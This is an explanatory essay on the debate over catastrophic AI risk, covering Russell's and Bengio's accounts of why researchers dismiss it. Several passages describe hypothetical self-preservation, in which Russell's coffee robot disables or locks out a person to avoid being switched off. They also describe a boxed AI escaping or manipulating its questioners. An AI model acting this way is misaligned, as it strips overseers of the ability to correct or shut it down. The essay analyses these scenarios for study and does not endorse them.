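# Russell and Bengio on why AI researchers resist the idea of catastrophic risk

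## The dispute among AI researchers before 2019

AI researchers disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. Both estimates appear in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

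Two researchers have tried to explain why so many of their colleagues dismiss catastrophic risk from AI. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig and discussed the question in a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method of training large layered networks on data. He wrote about his own earlier resistance in an August 2023 blog post. Their accounts raise the question of whether experts who dismiss a risk from their own work are weighing reasons or protecting themselves.

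### The risk in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, because people either misuse it or lose control of it. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to design a virus that kills ten million people. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The virus would not be an existential catastrophe, since the survivors could still rebuild and govern themselves. If machines permanently ran the world and nobody could overrule them, that would be an existential catastrophe even if no one had died.

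Most of the argument before 2019 was about superintelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Russell's worry about such a machine starts from what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A navigation program, for example, receives a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as driving time, and returns the route that minimizes it. If driving time is all that counts, the program may send heavy traffic past a primary school. Someone will notice and correct a navigation program, but Russell fears that a far more capable machine with an equally incomplete objective might act in advance to stop anyone from interfering, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. He compares it to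 the genie in the story, whose owner always needs the third wish to undo the first two.

Value alignment means making a machine's objectives match what people want. A route planner that gave weight to children's safety, which its users also care about, would be better aligned than one that counted only minutes. In January 2017 a conference on beneficial AI produced a list of principles, one of which called for highly autonomous systems whose goals could be "assured" to align with human values. Bengio signed the list. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said "assured" was a strong word, since much of what humans value is innate and hard for a machine to learn. He also agreed that he had not thought much about AI safety before the conference.

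### The exchange of 2016

The public dispute began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much smarter than people could do them almost unlimited harm, and that work on the problem should start long before anyone could build one. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued warnings. Many AI researchers thought the alarm was overblown, including Bengio, who changed his mind in 2023. Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* about machines that improve themselves beyond control, and Bengio replied that machine learning was slow, painstaking and specialized. "Really, our machines are dumb," he said. He did want researchers to discuss the consequences of AI, but he worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about a takeover.

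Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 AAAI, the field's main American scientific society, sent the anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honored for long and significant contributions. Its one question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

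Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5 percent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of their comments. One anonymous fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger", said the role of Bostrom's institute was to find existential threats, and compared him to Donald Trump.

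Russell was one of the eighty fellows who answered Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni had treated his answer, "more than 25 years", as evidence that experts saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had then treated a distant date as a denial of danger. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They noted that the same figures could as easily have run under the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the dates in his own surveys put too little weight on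 late arrival. In response to the fellows who answered "never", Dafoe and Russell recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

They also pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about the risk. In the survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Enthusiasts for the subject were probably overrepresented, because only 31 percent of the people approached completed the survey, compared with 64 percent at one conference devoted to building general intelligence.

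In a conciliatory response dated November 2, Etzioni apologized for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk on data, which his article had supplied. He did not answer the main objection, that his data were about something else.

Etzioni's view was milder than his headline. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview from that October, he considered whether AI could doom the human race over a thousand years or an indefinite future, and said, "Absolutely it's possible." But he did not want the long-term discussion to distract from jobs and weapons. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that the worry was reasonable on a horizon of 50 or 100 years. So Etzioni and Russell both expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, and both thought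 it could end badly. They disagreed about whether anyone should be working on the problem yet.

### Dates and dangers

The chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe this century is roughly the chance that it arrives this century multiplied by the chance that it then goes badly wrong. Etzioni's poll covers only its arrival. Two fellows could both tick "more than 25 years" and both give even odds that superintelligence arrives by 2100, but one might put the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at one in a thousand and the other at one in five. The first would estimate the overall risk at 0.05 percent and the second at 10 percent, two hundred times as high, even though they gave the same answer in the poll.

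If the fellows who answered "never" are right, superintelligence poses no risk. The misuse Bengio was worried about would still be a risk, since a weapon or a propaganda machine can do great damage without being smarter than people.

Timing does matter for deciding what to work on, but so does how long researchers need to make a powerful machine safe, and nobody asked the fellows about that either. If the machine is sixty years away and the safety work takes ten, Etzioni's priorities look sensible. Russell's look better if the work takes fifty years, or if researchers have no idea how long it will take.

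Dafoe was meanwhile helping with a larger survey of machine learning researchers, which had separate questions on timing and danger. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median estimate of 40 years until an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher also gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Two thirds thought the problem Russell had described was at least moderately important. Researchers could evidently expect such machines to be decades away and still take the risk seriously.

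None of these numbers is very solid, because the answers changed with the wording of the question. Researchers who were asked when the chance would reach 50 percent said in 40 years, while others who were asked for the chance in 40 years said 30 percent. When researchers were asked about particular occupations before being asked about all of them, the median rose to 90 years. The choice of question matters even more than its wording. Nearly a decade later, a team at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about 3 percent named existential risk. That 3 percent would not include someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance but worries more about disinformation.

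### Motives as an explanation

In 2016, most of those who explained their opponents' views by their motives were skeptics. The anonymous fellow thought Bostrom's job required him to find threats. When asked why Hawking kept warning about AI, Etzioni guessed that talking about black holes gets boring after a while. Russell used the same kind of explanation against the skeptics in 2019. After answering their objections, he suspected that tribalism was behind some of them.

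Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for people's tendency to judge evidence more leniently when it supports what they want to believe. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, distinguishes the wish to be accurate, which tends to make people think harder, from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, which skews what they think about. For example, a student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and then feels that the forecast is based on the facts. But Kunda insisted that people need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they usually give up the conclusion they want if they cannot build one. Thagard and Kunda (1987), in *Hot Cognition*, built this into a computer model that accepts an unwelcome conclusion if there is enough evidence, but requires more evidence than for a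 welcome one.

One source of such wishes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct. In a classic 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as fun. Those people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with an ordinary rating of about −0.45. Later work narrowed the theory, suggesting that dissonance arises when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because that threatens their picture of themselves as decent and intelligent. An AI researcher who began to suspect that decades of chosen work had helped to endanger everyone would fit this description fairly well. It is much harder to find out whether dissonance explains any particular researcher's doubts about catastrophic risk.

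### Kunda's caffeine experiment

Wishful thinking is hard to identify because people with different stakes usually have different beliefs to begin with. A 1965 study found that smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. Wishful thinking could explain this, but the smokers may also have thought cigarettes were fairly harmless before they read the report, and perhaps that was why they smoked.

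Kunda found a way around this in 1987. She had men and women read the same article, which warned that caffeine was dangerous for women because it was linked to fibrocystic disease, which the article described as a precursor of breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed a little, but heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ. The men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, so if heavy consumers simply knew or assumed something reassuring about it, the men should have shown the gap too. The gap among the women also appeared only when the article presented the health risk as serious.

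Other psychologists repeated the finding in 1992, and Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, extended it with 60 women at Stanford, 28 of them coffee drinkers. After reading a similar article, half the women filled in a questionnaire about their most important value, which was meant to strengthen their self-image. The other half filled in one about a value they cared little for. In the second group, coffee drinkers resisted the article more than the other women did. Coffee drinkers in the first group accepted it and said they meant to cut down. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. Easing the threat to the coffee drinkers' self-image seems to have changed what they believed.

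A fair test of motives must therefore show the same evidence to people with different stakes and rule out differences in what they already knew. Kunda added that researchers can also keep the stakes the same and reverse the message. In 1989, she and a colleague told some readers that caffeine worsened a disease and others that it slowed the disease. Heavy consumers doubted that caffeine worsened the disease, light consumers doubted that it slowed it, and both groups criticized the methods of the study they disliked.

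Etzioni and Russell had both spent their careers in AI, so a stake in the field's reputation cannot by itself explain why they disagreed in 2016. Their dispute falls far short of a proper test, which would present the same argument about losing control of AI to researchers who depend on the field for money and standing, and to people who know as much but do not depend on it. Ideally, the test would then be repeated with an equally good argument that AI is safe.

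### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if such a test found a large effect, it would not show that the skeptics were wrong. A psychological explanation describes someone's motives for holding a belief, and a belief held for bad motives can still be true.

*Caffeine consumption and fibrocystic breast disease* (1984), a study of 634 women with the disease and 1,066 without it, found that women who consumed more than 500 milligrams of caffeine a day had 2.3 times the odds of the disease. But Levinson and Dunn (1986) reviewed the medical literature, judged the evidence weak, and concluded that doctors need not tell otherwise healthy women with the disease to avoid caffeine. After their experiment, Sherman and colleagues took particular care to tell the volunteers that the content of the article was false. So the coffee drinkers who resisted the article had a motive for doubting it, but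 they were also right to doubt it. Experiments like Kunda's show that two groups judge the same evidence differently, but not which group judged it well. The women who drank little coffee may have been too easily convinced.

An expert's motives become relevant when listeners have to take the expert's word. In 2016 Etzioni justified his calm by saying that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. Anyone could check that claim without knowing what Etzioni hoped for, and AI can now do it. But he also cited his poll and asked whom people were going to trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood?" That is an appeal to testimony, since the experts in a poll give verdicts without reasons.

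An example with invented numbers shows how much an expert's motive can matter. A listener thinks a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An impartial expert would call it safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 20 percent of the time if it were dangerous, so hearing "safe" from that expert should raise the listener's confidence in its safety from 50 to about 82 percent (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.2). An expert with a career at stake might call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous, so hearing "safe" from that expert should raise the listener's confidence only to about 54 percent.

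The discount applies equally to someone whose institute exists to study threats. Nearly everyone who knows a subject well has a stake in it, so the listener needs some evidence that the motive has distorted the expert's judgment. If an expert would say "safe" no matter what, the listener learns nothing from hearing it and so has no reason to move from 50 percent toward "dangerous".

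## 2019: Russell's catalogue of objections and the first replies

Russell (2019) devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* to his colleagues' objections. He sorted them into denial (there is no problem), deflection (there is a problem, but nobody should work on it) and quick fixes that begin "can't we just". He said there might be reasonable objections, but he had yet to see one. The NZ Herald called him something of an outlier among AI researchers, although most researchers in the 2016 survey had taken the problem he described seriously.

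Nearly all of the chapter answers arguments. The remarks about motives take up perhaps two of its 26 pages.

### Denial

The chapter begins with remarks that Russell thinks the speakers would want to take back. He identifies them only as well-known AI researchers. One argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Russell replies that arithmetic is not intelligence and does not equip a machine to take over anything. Another argued that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will, to which Russell replies that there is a first time for everything. Both replies work, but because he gives no names, readers cannot check whether the researchers were arguing or joking. The calculator remark may also rest on a better argument, that engineers have built many machines that beat people at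 one task and this has never produced a machine with plans of its own. Russell's one-line reply does not address this argument.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to ask whether Google's search engine is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. But chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive because people let them. This refutes Kelly's conclusion, because one species can evidently control another's fate without surpassing it on every dimension. It does not show which abilities gave humans this control, or whether machines will acquire them.

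In 2016 a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell thought this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel gave no argument, and he asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His question is a strong answer to a claim of impossibility, but the panel wrote "probably" and was contrasting real AI with the robots in movies, so it may have been making a weaker claim than he thought.

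Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about the danger from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. He adds that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

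The asteroid example assumes a known collision, which is what Ng doubts. NASA's planetary defense program, which Russell also mentions, is a better example because it is working on solutions even though no known asteroid poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. Ng could still reply that engineers know what an asteroid is, while nobody in 2019 knew how a superintelligent machine would work.

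Other skeptics appealed to expertise. Etzioni compared people who feared AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said their fear came from not knowing what the technology would do. A *Popular Science* article reported that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, but Russell found that its author had interviewed four people, all of whom had said that long-term safety was important. Russell also pointed out that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction, and that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had raised concerns about AI. Their concerns show that the worry did not come only from ignorance, but not that it was justified. Etzioni's poll did not settle that question either.

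### Deflection

Some researchers answered talk of risk by saying that nobody can stop AI research. Russell replies that most people who raise the risk want safer designs, not a ban. He adds that scientists have held back before. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, and more than fifty countries prohibit inheritable changes to the human genome. But he admits that the precedent is mixed, because editing an embryo is a specific procedure that requires specialized equipment, and he knew of no plausible rule that would curtail AI research in the same way.

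Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, complained that critics of AI ignored its benefits, such as safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell answers that without the benefits nobody would be building the machines, and that an accident could destroy the benefits too. After Chernobyl, new nuclear plants opened at about a tenth of the previous rate. Russell's answer is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mentioning a risk means opposing the technology, but it does not show how much benefit is worth giving up for a given gain in safety.

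The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies would eliminate any serious risk from AI, and that calling attention to such risks was counterproductive. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so relying on it to justify silence is like not calling an ambulance after an accident because someone else will. This refutes the advice to keep quiet but not Pinker's optimism, since engineers may well solve the problem if enough people keep raising it.

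### Tribalism

Russell found no argument in the AI100 report, so he turned to motives and suspected two behind the panel's claim. One was that if human-level AI is impossible, researchers don't have to face the uncomfortable prospect of machines more capable than people. The other was tribalism, the instinct to defend the field against what feels like an attack. He also attributed the charge of Luddism to tribalism, and said that a threat to a lifelong vocation can make thoughtful people say regrettable things. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a shorter version for *IEEE Spectrum*, Russell left out the first motive and called tribalism "the main reason", though he still only suspected it.

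Russell's evidence for tribalism is thin. The panel may have given no argument because it thought the point was obvious, or because its report was about life in 2030. Russell found it odd that anyone would defend AI by saying it will never reach its goals. Etzioni's poll is also weak evidence against tribalism, because a quarter of the fellows answered "never" anonymously, when they had no need to show solidarity in public. They may have been protecting their peace of mind, but that would fit Russell's other explanation better.

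Under the heading "Tribalism", Russell writes that in the fights over nuclear power and genetically modified crops, supporters who admitted a problem looked like traitors to their own side, as did opponents who suggested a remedy. In 2016, advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, told Russell they feared the AI debate was going the same way. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't help distinguish researchers who doubt the risk out of loyalty from those who have thought about it and disagree.

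Russell also called Etzioni's kind of argument ad hominem, and one page later he attributed the charge of Luddism to tribalism. But he answered the objections separately, so his answers do not depend on whether he was right about his critics' motives.

### The coffee robot

According to Russell, perhaps the most common response among AI researchers was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. His answer relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its main objective. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

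To use invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 for getting the coffee, nothing else affects its score, and a person has a 1 percent chance of switching it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the person first, it is certain to get the coffee, so its expected score is 1. A machine that only maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the person to gain 0.01.

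The designers could subtract 0.05 for disabling a person. The robot would then get 0.95 for doing so, so it would leave the person alone. But if the chance of a switch-off rose to 10 percent, leaving the person alone would be worth 0.90, and the robot would disable the person despite the penalty. The penalty also covers only the harms that someone thought to list. If the robot could lock the person out of the kitchen instead, it would get the full 1 without disabling anyone.

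Russell's solution is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance that carrying on is worth 1 to its owner and a 10 percent chance that carrying on would do harm worth −20, and that the owner can tell which is true and will switch it off only to prevent the harm. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9, while disabling it is worth −1.1 (0.9 minus 2), so the robot has a reason to let its owner stop it.

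This works only if the owner notices the danger in time. It is also hard to decide which preferences the robot should consider, as Slate Star Codex's otherwise admiring *Book Review* explains. If the robot never considers that someone might value paper clips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, it cannot learn this from any evidence. But if it considers every conceivable pattern, it can hardly generalize from anything it sees.

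Russell was less dismissive of some other quick fixes. One was to put the machine "in a box", where it could only answer questions. He thought such a machine might try to break out to get more computing power, or manipulate people into asking easier questions. Yet when asked at a 2018 workshop what he would do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade, he said he would try to persuade developers to build a question-answering machine first. He thought it would be easier to control than one that acts in the world, and still worth trillions of dollars.

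### The Facebook debate

In September 2019, shortly before Russell's book came out, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where he worked, and Russell joined the argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

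Russell brought up the coffee robot, and Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand, but not of a standing order to keep the house supplied. He mainly argued that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He said they could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, and as a last resort could build a specialized machine to defeat the rogue one.

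LeCun also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. In the passage LeCun pasted in, Russell calls LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and adds, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms." The passage does not contain the word "stupid," but it is easy to see why LeCun took offense.

Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, because other people might retaliate. In the invented example, a 2 percent chance of fatal retaliation would reduce the value of an attack to 0.98, so the robot would do better to leave the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. His mathematics is correct for the problem he set, but it does not show how often real machines would face such a choice.

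LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one. Russell said companies were already giving machines the wrong objectives, for example when social media sites maximized clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had chosen the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun thought it proved that people correct their mistakes. They were both right about Facebook, but the example could not settle their dispute about machines that might stop people from correcting such mistakes. LeCun eventually said that this was perhaps where they disagreed, because he did not think people would accidentally build a machine that had an unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity.

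Bengio acted as mediator. He said the issue was whether people could handle misaligned values, and he thought it reasonable to expect that they would, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. Neither side had given such a figure, but his example shows how people could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do. If failure meant the death of eight billion people, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean eight million deaths on average.

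Bengio worried that even if safeguards existed, someone foolish or greedy for power might release a machine without them, and that more powerful machines would leave less time to correct mistakes. He agreed with LeCun that this was far from the Terminator stories and that such machines would not arrive soon. But he liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives, and thought it was not too early to start work.

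### The reviews

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell's book that October in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. One of Russell's examples was a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. Mitchell argued that a machine with general intelligence would not do this, because general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. In her view, the machine's objectives would develop together with its other abilities as it lived among people, rather than being inserted from outside. She admitted that she could not prove this, and thought such machines were "many decades, if not centuries" away.

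David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, made a similar complaint in a hostile review in *Nature*. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see how such a machine was intelligent. He thought Russell's account of intelligence was inconsistent and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

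Russell's chapter had already answered a version of this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand them perfectly well and disregard them, because nobody had made them part of its objective. He followed Bostrom, who holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Pinker conceded much of this in a conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He agreed that an agent's goals and its means of achieving them are logically independent, but added that anyone who has to persuade others is pushed toward treating those people's interests as equal to their own.

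Mitchell can accept that a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal is logically possible and still doubt that anyone would produce one. Her objection is about how minds develop, which Bostrom's principle cannot settle, while LeCun's is about what engineers will do. Neither was deflecting, since both gave reasons why a machine might turn out safe. Russell had given reasons to doubt that this was assured.

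Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, praised Russell's book in *Physics Today* but thought too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of problems such as algorithmic injustice (Dihal 2020, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*). Russell had hardly answered this objection. He had listed "more important things to focus on" among the deflections, but the part of the chapter on "whataboutery" deals with AI's benefits rather than rival problems. Dihal thought climate change and war were greater dangers than the arrival of superintelligence within a generation, though she offered no estimates. She still wanted "a few" brilliant people to study superintelligence. Russell had closed the chapter with a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander that skeptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary work.

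### How the premises have aged

In the Facebook debate, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that without the beginnings of a design for one they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long computer tasks by themselves, so that reason for waiting no longer applies. Mitchell's estimate of "centuries" also looks far too long. Russell and Pinker made a similar mistake in 2020, when they agreed that deep learning would stall unless researchers combined it with older ideas. Pinker thought it had partly stalled already, because a search for music players without a camera returned players with cameras. Language models now handle such requests easily.

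Mitchell had also quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suspected that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because its thoughts would have no access to its own circuits. He was partly right, since language models can get long multiplications wrong if they answer without working through the steps, even though they run on chips that do trillions of calculations a second. But a model can call a calculator program, so the limitation offers little protection.

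Other developments have favored the skeptics. Language models usually understand what a request means, including limits the user never mentions, so a machine that causes disaster by taking its orders too literally seems less likely than it did in 2019. LeCun had also said that machines would need objectives that people could train by interacting with them, and developers now routinely train models on human judgments of their answers. But Russell's reply to Brooks still applies, because a model can understand what people want without being reliably motivated to do it.

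## 2023 to 2026: Bengio's account of his own resistance

In a blog post of August 12, 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asked how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly about the risk. He offered his own change of mind as part of the answer, so he could report his motives firsthand, whereas Russell could only guess at those of his colleagues.

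Bengio began by correcting a May 31 BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing good for society. He was reconsidering whether his own research, which aimed to close the gap between AI and human intelligence, did more good than harm.

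### Before ChatGPT

Bengio started doing research in 1986, and for most of his career he treated AI as pure science. He hoped that a few simple principles could explain intelligence in animals and machines, much as a few laws explain much of physics. He gave little thought to misuse because the programs were so far from human abilities. After companies took up deep learning, he thought about its effects on society but expected regulation to deal with problems such as discrimination and autonomous weapons.

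Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* in draft. He understood the argument about misaligned machines intellectually but had not come to terms emotionally with what it meant for him and his career. He kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately, "somehow looking the other way".

Several beliefs made this comfortable. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arose. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, so it seemed hard to design safeguards for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and it never occurred to him that some code should not be available to everyone.

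The public record supports his memory of these beliefs. In 2016 he called the machines dumb, and when he mediated in the Facebook debate of 2019 he still thought dangerous ones were a long way off. His beliefs were not unusual, since the typical researcher in the 2016 survey also expected human-level machines to be decades away. But his belief that the danger was distant does not fully explain why he waited until 2023 to work on the problem himself, because he had already said in 2019 that it was not too early to start.

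### The new estimate

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better still, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had argued in some of his papers that deep learning lacked ingredients needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent two years on a training method that might supply them. He therefore had a particular reason to think the remaining gap could close soon.

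Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90 percent confidence. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same summer, gives the same range with 95 percent confidence and puts his earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years. The differences suggest that these were rough judgments, but in both accounts the earliest plausible date had moved much closer.

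Bengio found the new dates more alarming because of an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another, while people must pass on knowledge through speech, at about 39 bits per second. Many copies of a program can therefore learn in parallel and pool the results, so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass people.

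Bengio also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. On March 29 he signed an open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

By August, Bengio was often thinking about his 20-month-old grandson. He wrote that on some days he wished he could brush the whole subject away. He told TIME in a profile that year that it was like believing you had acted well all your life, then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone.

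### How comfort works

Bengio thinks the resistance begins with researchers' ordinary wish to see themselves as good people doing useful work. This view of themselves gives them the energy to continue. Evidence that their work could be very destructive threatens it, because accepting the evidence means questioning the value of what they have done. So they put the thought aside, or find a reassuring argument and look no further.

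This is close to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, and it fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible case for what they want to believe. The most important part of Bengio's case was that human-level AI seemed a century away. After ChatGPT it no longer seemed so distant, and he changed his mind within months.

Bengio's explanation differs from Russell's, which is tribalism, because it could also apply to a researcher working alone, with no group to defend. It does not require greed either, since TIME noted that higher salaries in industry had never tempted Bengio to leave the university.

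Bengio thought cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his own judgment, and he asked people with strong views on either side to examine the emotions behind their certainty. In the FAQ he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced" there was no need to worry. That wish makes it less likely that he simply enjoyed being alarmed, though by then he had taken a public position that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

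### Averaging the views

Bengio's remedy comes from statistics. Several curves can pass through the same points and diverge where there are no points. Someone who picks a single curve will make confident predictions there, although the data equally support very different ones. Bengio thinks researchers make the same mistake when they extend their experience of today's AI to machines smarter than people. He recommends the Bayesian approach, which keeps every view consistent with facts and logic, gives each a weight, and averages their predictions.

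Suppose a researcher gives 60 percent weight to the view that the risk of catastrophe is zero, 30 percent to the view that it is 5 percent, and 10 percent to the view that it is 30 percent. The average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.5 percent, and two thirds of it comes from the view with the least weight. The researcher should act as if the risk were 4.5 percent, even while thinking there is probably no risk.

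The method makes it hard to ignore an opponent, but the choice of weights can easily be biased. Giving Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent a weight of 5 percent would add almost 5 percentage points, more than the entire first average. A researcher who finds his view unbearable can give it almost no weight and still describe the result as Bayesian.

In the FAQ, Bengio tried to make the estimates more disciplined by dividing the catastrophe into steps. He asked experts for the chance that a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI within ten years. Assuming it could, he asked for the chances that someone would deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal and that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Finally, he asked for the chance that existing defenses would hold. With answers of 50, 50, 40 and 80 percent, the chance of at least one of the two dangers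 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent, and the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 percent.

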